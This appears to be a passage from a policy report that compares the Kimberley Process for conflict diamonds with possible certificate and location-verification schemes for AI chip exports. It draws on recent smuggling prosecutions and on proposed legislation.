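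The country declared exports of 365,917 carats in 2012 and 10,653 in 2016. By 2022 declared exports had recovered only to 118,044 carats, about a third of the 2012 level. By this measure the trade ban was very costly.

However, most of the diamonds still left the country. Experts told Beevor that dealers had smuggled perhaps 10% to 20% of the country's diamonds before 2013, and some thought less than 10%. A former member of the UN panel that investigated the country said that most illicit sellers later took only 10% to 20% of their stones to the official export office and sold the rest across the border. Estimates of the total smuggled from 2016 to 2020 range from $183 million to $240 million, or roughly $37 million to $48 million a year. The country's reported production had averaged about $51 million a year from 2004 to 2013. The comparison is rough, because prices changed and the smuggling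 estimates are uncertain, but it suggests that smugglers were soon exporting most of what legal dealers had exported before.

Some of this would have happened without a ban. Diamond diggers may work for months without finding a stone, so they need a backer who pays for food and tools and trusts them to hand over what they find. Militias drove many of these backers, who were often Muslim traders, into Cameroon. The UN sanctioned one of the best-connected buying houses, Badica, in 2015. The suspension left the remaining legal buyers with less money to fund digging. As early as 2014, IPIS observed that the ban seemed to have hurt legitimate traders more than armed groups.

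Official checks also discouraged people from trading legally. Until 2019, a monitoring team had to inspect each parcel from the permitted districts before export, and parcels sometimes waited one to three months. The team now checks photographs after the stones have left, looking for the mix of sizes, colours and clarity typical of the south-west. A former member told Beevor that the pictures are often poor and arrive months late. By then a suspicious parcel has usually been sold and dispersed.

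Many miners switched to gold, which they can sell to a local shopkeeper without a certificate or a foreign buyer. The suspension was one reason, and the sharp rise in the gold price in 2020 was another. Another former member of the UN panel thought that armed groups' total income had probably not fallen, only shifted from diamonds to gold. The study by Binzel and colleagues ends in 2013, so it would not have captured this shift.

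From 2005, Venezuelan officials regularly failed to issue certificates, and smugglers took most of the country's diamonds to sell in neighbouring Guyana. Venezuela voluntarily withdrew from the scheme in 2008, but this may have made little difference to its miners because they could already sell through Guyana, which was a member.

### How large was the discount?

There is little evidence on price, and most of it comes from the Central African Republic. Beevor reports that the country's diamonds sold for less after 2013, apparently in part because buyers feared sanctions, and that Cameroonian dealers travelled into territory held by armed groups to take advantage of the lower prices. But she found that smugglers often offered miners more than the licensed buying houses had. Smugglers could afford to do this because they did not pay for months of digging in advance.

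These findings are compatible. The suspension made stones worth less to legal buyers, but the smugglers who replaced those buyers had lower costs and competed with each other for stones.

This competition limits the discount. Suppose a stone would sell for $1,000 with a valid certificate, and smuggling it across the border and obtaining papers costs $150. A dealer who offers the miner $500 will probably lose the stone to another who offers $700 or $800. The discount on stones outside the scheme will therefore tend towards the lowest cost of getting them back in. A stricter ban increases the discount only if it raises that cost.

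### How uncertified stones got through

Forgery is the most obvious method. The Kimberley Process has warned the public about fake certificates in the names of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Angola, Malaysia and Ghana. These certificates had been shown to traders, and the warnings do not establish that customs officers accepted them. Some of the forgers may only have wanted to swindle a buyer.

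Smuggled diamonds are harder to catch when they carry a genuine certificate. Belgian authorities seized diamonds in Antwerp that had come through Dubai with a Kimberley certificate naming the Democratic Republic of the Congo as their origin. Investigators concluded that people linked to Badica had bought them in Séléka-controlled areas of the Central African Republic and smuggled them out through the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The UN sanctioned Badica and its Antwerp sister company, Kardiam, on this evidence. Former members of the UN panel told Beevor that Badica was far from the only company to buy from armed groups, but it was the only one they had enough proof against.

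Smugglers usually take the stones into a neighbouring member state, most often Cameroon, and either obtain a certificate there or send them on to a trading hub. Many buyers look for these stones in Garoua-Boulaï, a Cameroonian border town that is much closer to some of the mines than the capital, where the law requires miners and dealers to sell. Other smugglers fly stones directly to a hub, where dealers can put them into parcels of mixed origin or have them cut, and the scheme does not cover cut stones.

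All of these methods except crude forgery require a member state whose officials cannot tell, or do not ask, where the stones came from, and better certificates would not help much with that.

### When the abuser is a government

Many of the Kimberley scheme's founders thought it failed in Zimbabwe, even though the certificates worked as intended. Soldiers took control of the Marange diamond fields in late 2008. Human Rights Watch counted at least 107 deaths in the operation, and other sources put the number above 200. The army then used forced labour, including child labour, to mine the diamonds, which Zimbabwe exported with lawful certificates.

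The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebel movements against legitimate governments, so the definition does not cover crimes by a government's army. Zimbabwe promised reforms in 2009 to avoid suspension, but the army stayed in control, and members agreed in November 2011 to let exports continue. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped found the scheme, left a month later.

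The definition also stops covering rebels once they take power. François Bozizé's forces exploited diamonds before they seized power in the Central African Republic in 2003. Members suspended the country for two months, then readmitted it after accepting his assurances as president. More recently, the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, reportedly acquired links to a diamond trading company there. Its diamonds do not count as conflict diamonds either, because the group fought for the government.

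Members tried and failed to widen the definition in 2019, 2022 and 2025. At the 2025 meeting, Western countries wanted the definition to cover state armed forces, while many African producers objected that this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The latest annual meeting, in New Delhi, ended on 4 December 2026 without agreement. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the head of the World Diamond Council had asked delegates for "a decision on two words", and will now ask Ghana, the next chair, to take up the question. Campaign groups that observe the scheme complained that members could not even agree to acknowledge concerns about diamonds financing Russia's war in Ukraine. Members did settle administrative matters, including how to fund the secretariat from 2027 to 2029, as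 IANS reports.

Russia mined about a quarter of members' diamonds by weight between 2004 and 2013, so the Russian case matters commercially as well as politically. Russian stones travel with valid certificates, so the G7 countries acted outside the scheme. They banned direct imports of Russian diamonds from January 2024, and in March 2024 they began extending the ban to Russian stones cut and polished in other countries. Customs officers enforcing this need to know where a stone came from even after it has been mixed with others and polished. They cannot get this from a Kimberley certificate, so the G7 rules depend on separate proof of origin, from mine to importer.

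### What came from the ban and what from the certificate

The ban caused most of the losses suffered by suspended governments. The Central African Republic's official exports collapsed when members refused to accept its diamonds, even though it already had a working certificate system. The ban is probably also the main reason so many governments passed diamond laws within months. A ban should have a similar effect on other goods wherever a government has a large open trade to lose and members control most of the market.

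The certificates produced records that reveal when a country such as the Republic of Congo exports more diamonds than it can account for. They did much less to identify individual stones. The scheme was weakest against diamonds smuggled into a member state and certified there. This kind of smuggling would be more expensive for a product whose units officials can identify individually.

No one can separate the certificates' effects on war or on trade between members from the ban's. Both rules took effect in January 2003, and all the major African exporters joined from the start, so no group of countries had only one of them. Fighting fell during 2002, before the ban existed. If the scheme contributed, it must have been through early certificates or the expectation of the coming rules, and the end of two wars is a simpler explanation.

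Diamonds are a poor guide to how much delay would cost chip buyers. A rough diamond smuggled and sold a year late is worth about as much as before, apart from changes in the market, so its owner loses little. An AI chip that arrives a year late has lost part of its useful life, so the same delay could cost its buyer considerably more.

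## How do AI chips get past export papers today?

The smugglers in most recent American prosecutions seem to have filed false export papers. Diamond dealers do much the same when they obtain a genuine Kimberley certificate for stones from a suspended country. The court record is therefore a useful guide to which statements on a chip certificate people would falsify and who might catch them.

An American exporter has to file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for anything that needs an export licence. The exporter declares the type of goods, the recipient and the final destination. Sellers of AI servers may also ask the buyer to sign a statement about who will use them. If nothing on the declaration calls for a licence, the shipment can leave without BIS reviewing the buyer.

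The cases below are at different stages. A criminal complaint is an agent's sworn statement that there are grounds for a charge, and an indictment is a formal charge by a grand jury. Both are only accusations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five federal cases. It reports some guilty pleas, some judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't say which cases the judgments or the ruling came from. The cases also cover only schemes that investigators found, and the ones they missed may be better run.

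### Houston: chips declared as adapters

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

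The invented brand comes from the cases against two other men, the head of a Virginia IT company and the owner of a New York technology company. In *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent swears that an undercover officer visited a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025 and watched two workers replace or cover Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN". Agents could find no trace of a company by that name. By the next day the boxes had labels calling the contents an "Adapter Group", with new serial numbers. BIS later detained about $30 million worth of equipment.

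Hsu has admitted to smuggling, and agents say they saw the relabelling themselves. Prosecutors allege that the New York businessman directed the relabelling and that the Virginia executive later helped the owners try to recover the goods. Both men pleaded not guilty and were to face a jury in Houston, according to The Wire China.

Relabelling would get around a certificate scheme altogether. Customs officers would ask for a certificate only when a shipment was declared as AI chips, so a dealer who declared the chips as adapters would not need one. The lie would be on the ordinary customs declaration, and there would be no false certificate to find.

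From March to May 2025, a New York shipping company filed export papers for a series of shipments of "adapter" goods to a freight facility near Toronto's airport. It marked the goods as needing no licence and left the classification code blank. The filings named a Colorado company as the exporter, but its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. An official who had looked at the filings together would have had good reason to inspect the goods.

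The warehouse company also had a clue, because its client's orders gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but didn't describe their contents. So did the American supplier, which had sold at least $60 million worth of chips to Hao Global, a Houston company. In *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China*, Dennis (2026) quotes the local US attorney, who called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

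### Tampa: a property company that bought chips

In the Tampa case, prosecutors allege that the declared buyer, a Florida company called Janford Realtor, was a front that had never completed a property deal. Dennis reports that its operators received $3.89 million from China, and that the group exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a second shipment of 50 H200s. Prosecutors brought the case in November 2025, and its progress is unclear from press reports a year later.

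A certificate naming Janford as the buyer would have been correct on that point, and an official who checked a register would have found the company. But the certificate would have been false about the end user, the organisation that was going to run the chips. The supplier was probably in the best position to notice, since it could have asked why an estate agency needed 400 of them.

Sellers sometimes ask buyers questions, and the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a scheme that allegedly failed because the seller did. In October 2023 a man from Atlanta ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company in the name of a Thai firm, for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. He certified in writing that the servers were not going there, and in January he paid more than $20 million towards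 them.

Then he asked the seller to copy two associates on its e-mails about a compliance review. The seller replied that one of them had a company in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was on the list. The chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not. The sale fell through, as did a second order for 500 servers, placed in April 2024 in the name of another Thai firm. Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026, but the charges have not been proven.

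A few questions from the seller and the chipmaker, rather than the signed certification, stopped this order. The order's size must have helped, because a company is likely to look closely at an unknown customer who wants $170 million worth of servers. A reseller with a few hundred chips to sell has less reason to check and fewer staff to do it.

### Los Angeles: a lawful first destination

Agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Los Angeles-area company, on 1 October 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), a three-count indictment charges him with smuggling servers to China, allegedly by using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the alleged unlicensed exports to 2023 and 2024. The case is at an early stage.

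The servers left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Prosecutors say neither destination required a licence at the time, and EconoTimes reports that the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left.

If the United States and Malaysia had both belonged to a Kimberley-style scheme, American officials would have correctly certified a shipment to Kuala Lumpur, and Malaysian officials would have correctly confirmed that it arrived. The confirmation of receipt, which looked like the most promising part of the diamond procedure for chips, would not have exposed the diversion. Malaysian customs would have had the best chance of catching it when the servers left the country, but only if the dealer declared them honestly or an officer opened the crates.

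Sometimes the first set of papers does contain a clue. In a separate case near Los Angeles, the Department of Justice accuses two people connected with a company, ALX Solutions, of exporting chips to China without a licence. The company allegedly made at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding firms in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders move other people's goods and have no obvious use for a steady supply of AI chips, so anyone who checked the declared recipients' business could have seen that the papers didn't name the true customer.

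The November 2026 BIS rule has since closed part of this route, because officials can now question most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore before the goods leave. Officials still depend on others to find out where the servers go afterward.

### Super Micro: inspectors who counted replicas

In the Super Micro case, people did go and check. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men: Wally Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the company's board; the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and its chief executive says the accused deceived the company.

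The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, directed by the defendants, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and presented itself as the end user. Many of the servers allegedly went from American assembly lines to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the buyer, and then to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

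A certificate for the journey to Taiwan could have been entirely true, but one for the next leg would have named the wrong end user. The smugglers could not have obtained a certificate for the last leg, so they would have had to hide the goods, as they allegedly did even without a certificate requirement.

Super Micro's compliance staff became uneasy as the buyer's orders grew. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that they put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and the Taiwan manager allegedly took steps to remove the holds. The manager also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though the buyer had enough data-centre space for its orders.

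In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working replicas and the real servers had already gone to China. According to EconoTimes, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for 19 December that year. Prosecutors say a recording from the day before shows Sun and others swapping serial-number stickers so that the replicas would match the records. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

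Counting boxes and stickers shows only whether the right number of correctly labelled objects is in the room. The replicas could pass because they were built to look right, but asking to see one switched on would probably have exposed them. Asking the landlords named on the leases could also have helped.

Sun has admitted part of this. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Under a plea agreement dated 12 November, he must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask for it. The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

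His plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy to divert servers, but it does not prove every detail in the indictment or anyone else's guilt. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, and the former Taiwan manager is still at large.

### Taiwan: a real data centre with too little space

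On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China, some of them through Indonesia and Japan. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) reports that officials seized the other 56 at Taiwan's border. If the allegations are right, Taiwan's export checks stopped more than two-fifths of the servers after the sellers' own checks had let the order through.

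In this case, the allegedly false statement was about where the servers would run. Nvidia and Super Micro both require a visit to the customer's site for orders of more than eight units. A senior Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee, both among the accused, allegedly took unsuspecting colleagues to a real data centre and concealed that the declared user, Flying Tiger, had leased far too little space there for the servers. The data centre's operator could presumably have told the visitors how much space Flying Tiger was renting.

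In both the Taiwanese and the Super Micro cases, prosecutors accuse company insiders of undermining the checks. A government that relies on a seller's audit also relies on staff who may gain from the sale.

Mills also reports that breaking US chip export controls is not a crime under Taiwanese law, and that prosecutors therefore charged eight of the nine with breach of trust and forgery. Mills is the only source for this, but it is plausible, because one country's export regulations do not normally create crimes in another and the charges fit the explanation. Even if Mills is right, Taiwan may have export controls of its own, and they may apply to AI chips in some cases.

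No verdict has been reported yet. Prosecutors want sentences of up to five years for seven of the defendants, while the main US charge against Liaw carries up to 20 years. Members of a Kimberley-style scheme would write its rules into their own law, so if Taiwan joined, its courts could punish the false statement about the shipment directly.

### Chips and rough stones compared

AI chips shipped in servers are worth much less per kilogram than diamonds. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the eight chips in a typical server are worth about $250,000. The server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so this comes to around $2,000 a kilogram. The Republic of Congo's reported diamond output is worth about $130,000 a kilogram, and the Central African Republic's perhaps five times as much.

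A million dollars' worth of rough diamonds would therefore fit in a rucksack, while the same value in AI chips would fill four servers that together weigh half a tonne. At that rate, the $300 million worth of servers in the Los Angeles case would have weighed roughly 150 tonnes.

| | Rough diamonds | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Value per kilogram | Roughly $130,000 to $700,000, going by average output in two African countries | Roughly $2,000 in a server; more as loose parts |
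| Number of producers | Mines in many countries, and large numbers of people digging by hand | One dominant designer and one dominant foundry |
| Ease of splitting | Very easy; each stone keeps its full value | Fairly easy, into servers, boards or single modules, but large projects need thousands together |
| Ease of changing appearance | Mixing hides a stone's origin, and cutting alters it for good | New labels and boxes change only the outside |
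| Identity of its own | None that officials can routinely check | A printed serial number, and on modern chips a device identity |
| Must stay connected and supported | No | Needs power, cooling and software; the maker's support helps but does not seem essential |

Servers are heavy, so smugglers who move them in bulk need warehouses, freight companies and customs declarations, all of which leave records that can be compared. A dealer carrying diamonds from the Central African Republic into Cameroon, by contrast, can avoid papers until selling them.

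AI chips can be shipped without the bulky servers that house them, which makes consignments easier to split. The Houston inventory included loose modules, eight-chip boards and complete servers, so a certificate scheme that covered only complete servers would have missed most of it.

The biggest difference between chips and diamonds is that chips are harder to disguise. Once a smuggled diamond has been cut, nobody can compare the rough stone with its description. The workers in New Jersey could cover every Nvidia label, but they had to leave the chips intact for the buyer to use. An inspector who knows a chip is there and can get it running can therefore identify it even if it has been relabeled.

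Withholding manufacturer support gives limited leverage over buyers of diverted systems. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes Nvidia as saying it provides no service or support for such systems. That makes a broken server harder to repair and probably lowers what a careful buyer will pay. But if prosecutors are right about the sums involved, Chinese customers have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on servers without that support.

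## What would a certificate for AI chips have to record and prove?

A certificate for AI chips would have to identify every chip in a shipment and name the data centre where it will run. It would also have to remain provisional after delivery until someone confirmed that the chips were working at that site. In several of the alleged smuggling schemes, the servers reached the declared country before being diverted.

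Most of the technology for such a certificate exists. It is harder to keep the record accurate for years after the chips cross the border, as owners sell, repair and scrap them.

### One shipment, from factory to data centre

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 100 servers, each with eight AI chips, to a company with a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Both Taiwan and Malaysia belong to the scheme.

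The record starts at the factory, where the chip's designer enters each chip's identity in a registry. The server maker then records which eight chips it put in each server. Smugglers also trade loose modules and eight-chip boards, so the registry needs a separate entry for each chip, with the server listed as a detail that can change.

The server maker applies to Taiwan's exporting authority for a certificate, which lists:

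- the device identity and printed serial number of each of the 800 chips
- the server or board that holds each chip
- the seller, the buyer and any agent between them
- the organisation that will run the chips, if it isn't the buyer
- the address and owner of the data centre
- the date by which the chips must be working there.

An official checks that the registry lists the server maker as the holder of all 800 chips, then asks the Malaysian authority whether the data centre exists and has room for them. To help judge this, the authority can ask the landlord whether the buyer has leased enough power. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts, so the 100 servers would need about a megawatt before cooling.

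When the crates arrive, Malaysian customs officers count them, open a few and confirm receipt. A diamond certificate would be complete at that point, but here the confirmation is only provisional. The buyer has until the deadline, say 60 days, to install the servers and have every chip prove its identity from the declared site. If only 790 chips do so, the certificate stays open for the other ten, and the authorities can refuse the buyer any new certificate until it accounts for them.

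### Resale, repair and scrap

A certificate that covers only border crossings would not record what happens to the chips afterwards inside Malaysia. The registry has to record that, with a rule that the last recorded holder is responsible for each chip.

If the company sells ten servers to a firm across town, it should remain responsible for them until the new owner has accepted the entry and the chips have checked in from their new site. Otherwise a dealer could escape responsibility by selling to a front company. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, goes further and recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. This is probably wise, because an owner who has sold chips to a smuggler is unlikely to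 report it.

Breaking up a server is simpler. Each chip keeps its entry, and only the server field changes.

Repairs give a smuggler an excuse, since a chip sent away for repair stops checking in and may never return. Knowing the normal replacement rate would help officials judge such claims. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the buyer near Kuala Lumpur would replace three or four of its 800 chips annually, and a report of 80 would justify a visit. But the study's rate is based on only about five replacements a year, and heavily used commercial clusters may well wear out more chips, so a scheme would need to collect its own figures.

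Scrapping is the hardest case to verify, because a destroyed chip and a smuggled one both stop checking in. The owner should have to hand over the chip, or at least the part that holds its key, before the registry closes the entry. If a chip reported as scrapped checked in again, officials would know that someone had lied.

### Asking a chip to identify itself

A printed serial number fails because anyone who has seen it can copy it. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants did this with replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an owner could move the number from one chip to another.

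To give a chip a device identity, the designer assigns it a pair of mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays inside the chip and a public key that goes into the registry. To check the chip, an inspector's computer sends it a long random number, called a challenge. The chip uses its private key to turn the challenge into a signature and sends that back. The inspector's computer then uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from the matching private key. A recorded reply can't be reused, because the next challenge will be different.

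A replica has no key, so it fails this test. A smuggler might connect the replica to the internet and forward the challenge to the real chip in China, which would sign it correctly. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from outside networks before the test, or by timing the reply.

Testing the key takes longer than reading a sticker because the server has to be running. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening quickly by serial number and using the key for confirmation.

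### What today's chips can already do

Recent Nvidia chips already contain the key needed for location checks. James Petrie, a computing security expert at the Future of Life Institute, found this in Nvidia's documentation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Researchers have built a rudimentary location check on the H100. The remaining work is mostly an update to the chip's built-in software, which by one estimate could take as little as six months. For older chips, the certificate may have to rely on serial numbers and inspections.

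Nvidia now has a working tool for locating its chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the free tool, Fleet Intelligence. It covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is a small fraction of the AI chips Nvidia sells in a year. The requirement has no announced start date and would not cover resellers that run no cloud service.

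Two improvements would probably need new hardware. One is a key that a well-funded laboratory cannot extract. If a government got the key out of a smuggled chip, a cheap computer in Malaysia could answer challenges in the chip's place. The other is a chip that reliably stops working outside its permitted country. An owner with physical access to the chip could probably get around a software lock. Major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, and chips already sold would not have them. A scheme that began soon would therefore have to detect diversion rather than disable diverted chips.

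### Measuring distance by signal delay

A valid signature shows which chip replied but not where it is. Satellite positioning helps little because the signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. The favoured method is to time how long the chip takes to reply to a challenge from a "landmark", a trusted server at a known location.

Light in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance:

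**maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds**

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 800 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. The landmark's operator can therefore rule out China without knowing the route of the cables in between.

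A reply after 30 milliseconds is much less informative, because it shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres, a range that includes much of southern China. The method can prove that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because a busy network or an indirect route could delay a reply from across town just as much.

The required reply time depends on the distance to the border. Mainland China is less than 200 kilometres from Taipei, so a landmark in Taipei would need replies within about 2 milliseconds. That includes the time the chip spends computing its signature, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit on the chip's distance unless the operator can safely subtract it. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).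 At that accuracy, signal delay can distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen and so confirm the country on a certificate, but it cannot confirm the building.

Avellar and Grunewald describe ways to cheat a location check even though no signal can travel faster than light. A smuggler could use a private fibre line, which is faster than ordinary internet routes, to make a distant chip seem closer. This works only if the regulator has set a generous limit on delay, which it may be tempted to do because a strict one would fail honest data centres with poor connections. An attacker who took control of a landmark could do more damage by falsifying the measurement itself. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest, whereas Nvidia's own system relies on servers that Nvidia runs.

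The method also doesn't work while chips are in crates or switched off. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but this tactic is for suspicious shipments and would be hard to apply to every shipment. For the rest, the scheme depends on its installation deadline and on treating a long period without a signal as a reason to visit.

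### Other checks, and what they cost

Avellar and Grunewald compare signal delay with five other ways to check where a chip is. The ratings are theirs.

| Check | How it works | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export paperwork | An auditor traces a sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs | Low | Forged documents and hidden ownership |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit and compare the chips with the records | High | Labour and travel; replicas can fool a careless inspector |
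| Remote video inspection | Fixed cameras send live pictures from the data centre | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Guided video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them | Medium | Staging or AI-generated video |
| Random return request | The owner must send in a particular chip at short notice | High | Swapped serial numbers or replicas |
| Signal delay | A landmark times the chip's reply | High | Works only on chips that are running and connected |

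Auditors can make video inspections harder to fake with unpredictable requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Return requests avoid the problem by requiring the owner to ship the chip to an inspector at a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. But a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so 48 hours might be long enough for a smuggler to fetch one chip back. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, which would help most if the courier collected the chip from the declared data centre.

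Checking location by signal delay is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark estimate matches Transformer's figure of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even the top figure comes to about two dollars for each chip Nvidia expected to sell in 2025. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier report from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, suggested that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

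CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the main benefit to be leads for investigators, who would have to inspect sites in person. The number of investigators is likely to be the main constraint. The US administration has requested $450 million for all of BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They propose letting accredited private auditors do much of the work, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

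### How many servers should an inspector check?

An inspector can detect missing servers by checking a random sample. Suppose that 10% of the 2,107 servers that Super Micro's compliance team recorded were missing. The inspector would need 29 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server, because the chance that all 29 were there would be 0.9^29, or just under 5%.

Small losses take many more checks to find. If 1% of the servers were missing, or about 21, the same formula gives 299 checks. The exact figure is about 280, because an inspector would not check the same server twice.

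This assumes that the inspector can tell a working server from a dummy. If the inspector recognised only half of the dummies, the 10% case would take 59 checks instead of 29. If the inspector recognised none, checking all 2,107 would find nothing, which is what prosecutors say happened. Challenging the keys of a few dozen chips would therefore be more useful than counting every sticker.

The owner also must not know in advance which servers the inspector will pick, or have time to borrow others. Inspectors don't need to sample connected chips, because a landmark can challenge every one each week. Inspectors can then spend their time on the chips that fail to reply.

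### Who should keep the record?

A Kimberley-style scheme would leave certification to governments. They can refuse a shipment, punish a false statement and ask another government for help, but they tend to be slow.

The alternative is a registry based on automatic reports from a few large chip designers, server makers and cloud companies, which already know where most AI chips go first. BIS set a precedent by requiring data centres with a special advance approval to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For sales by the largest companies, a registry would probably be faster and more complete than certificates. It would be weakest among small resellers, where many of the alleged schemes began. Companies that profit from a sale also have a reason not to check it too carefully.

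An older model comes from the Cold War, when the United States and its allies coordinated limits on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc and China through a committee called COCOM. Before the exporter could get a licence for certain goods, the importer had to obtain an *import certificate* from its own government, promising to bring the goods into the country and not to send them elsewhere without permission. Once the goods arrived, that government could issue a *delivery verification* for the exporter's authorities. Adding an import certificate to the Kimberley procedure would be useful because it involves the importing government before the goods leave. But a delivery verification, like a Kimberley confirmation of receipt, shows only that the goods arrived.

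The Chip Security Act would instead have the United States follow its own exports, with no foreign government's agreement.

| Design | Who keeps the record | What happens after delivery | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State certificates | Member governments | Nothing, unless members add a registry | Sales inside a country |
| Company registry | Chip designers, server makers and cloud companies | Holders report each transfer | Small resellers, and companies that gain from a sale |
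| Import and delivery certificates | Importing and exporting governments | The importer is bound by a promise | No later check on the promise |
| Chip Security Act | The US Commerce Department, if it chooses | Audits, company statements or signal checks | Chips inside the United States, and those outside US export law |

These designs are more useful together. Companies could supply the data, the importing government could vouch for the site before export, and the chips themselves could be used to confirm that they arrived. The state certificate would then make the registry's entries legally binding.

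### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), filed in June, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips going abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chips to a country under a US arms embargo or to any other country the department names. The rule would also apply to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country, so it would cover local resales that a border certificate misses.

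Instead of signal delay, the text would also accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, or regular statements from a reliable company, usually one with a US headquarters, that it still controls all its chips. The department may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which would amount to a registry, and may require companies to supply the information. Rehman objects that the record is optional, and that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. The arithmetic above supports the second objection, because sampling works badly if the owner can prepare for it.

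The bill has become looser over time. The original version of May 2025 allowed 180 days rather than a year. A discussion draft from that August, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), would have required licence holders to promptly report credible signs of diversion. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 still required a duty to report chips that fail their checks, but under the June text the department's rule only "may include" one.

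In July 2025, industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of whether they were technically feasible. The June text requires such a review, with a public assessment due within 210 days. Nvidia's tool now covers 100,000 chips, which weakens the argument of some critics who doubted that tracking could work at scale.
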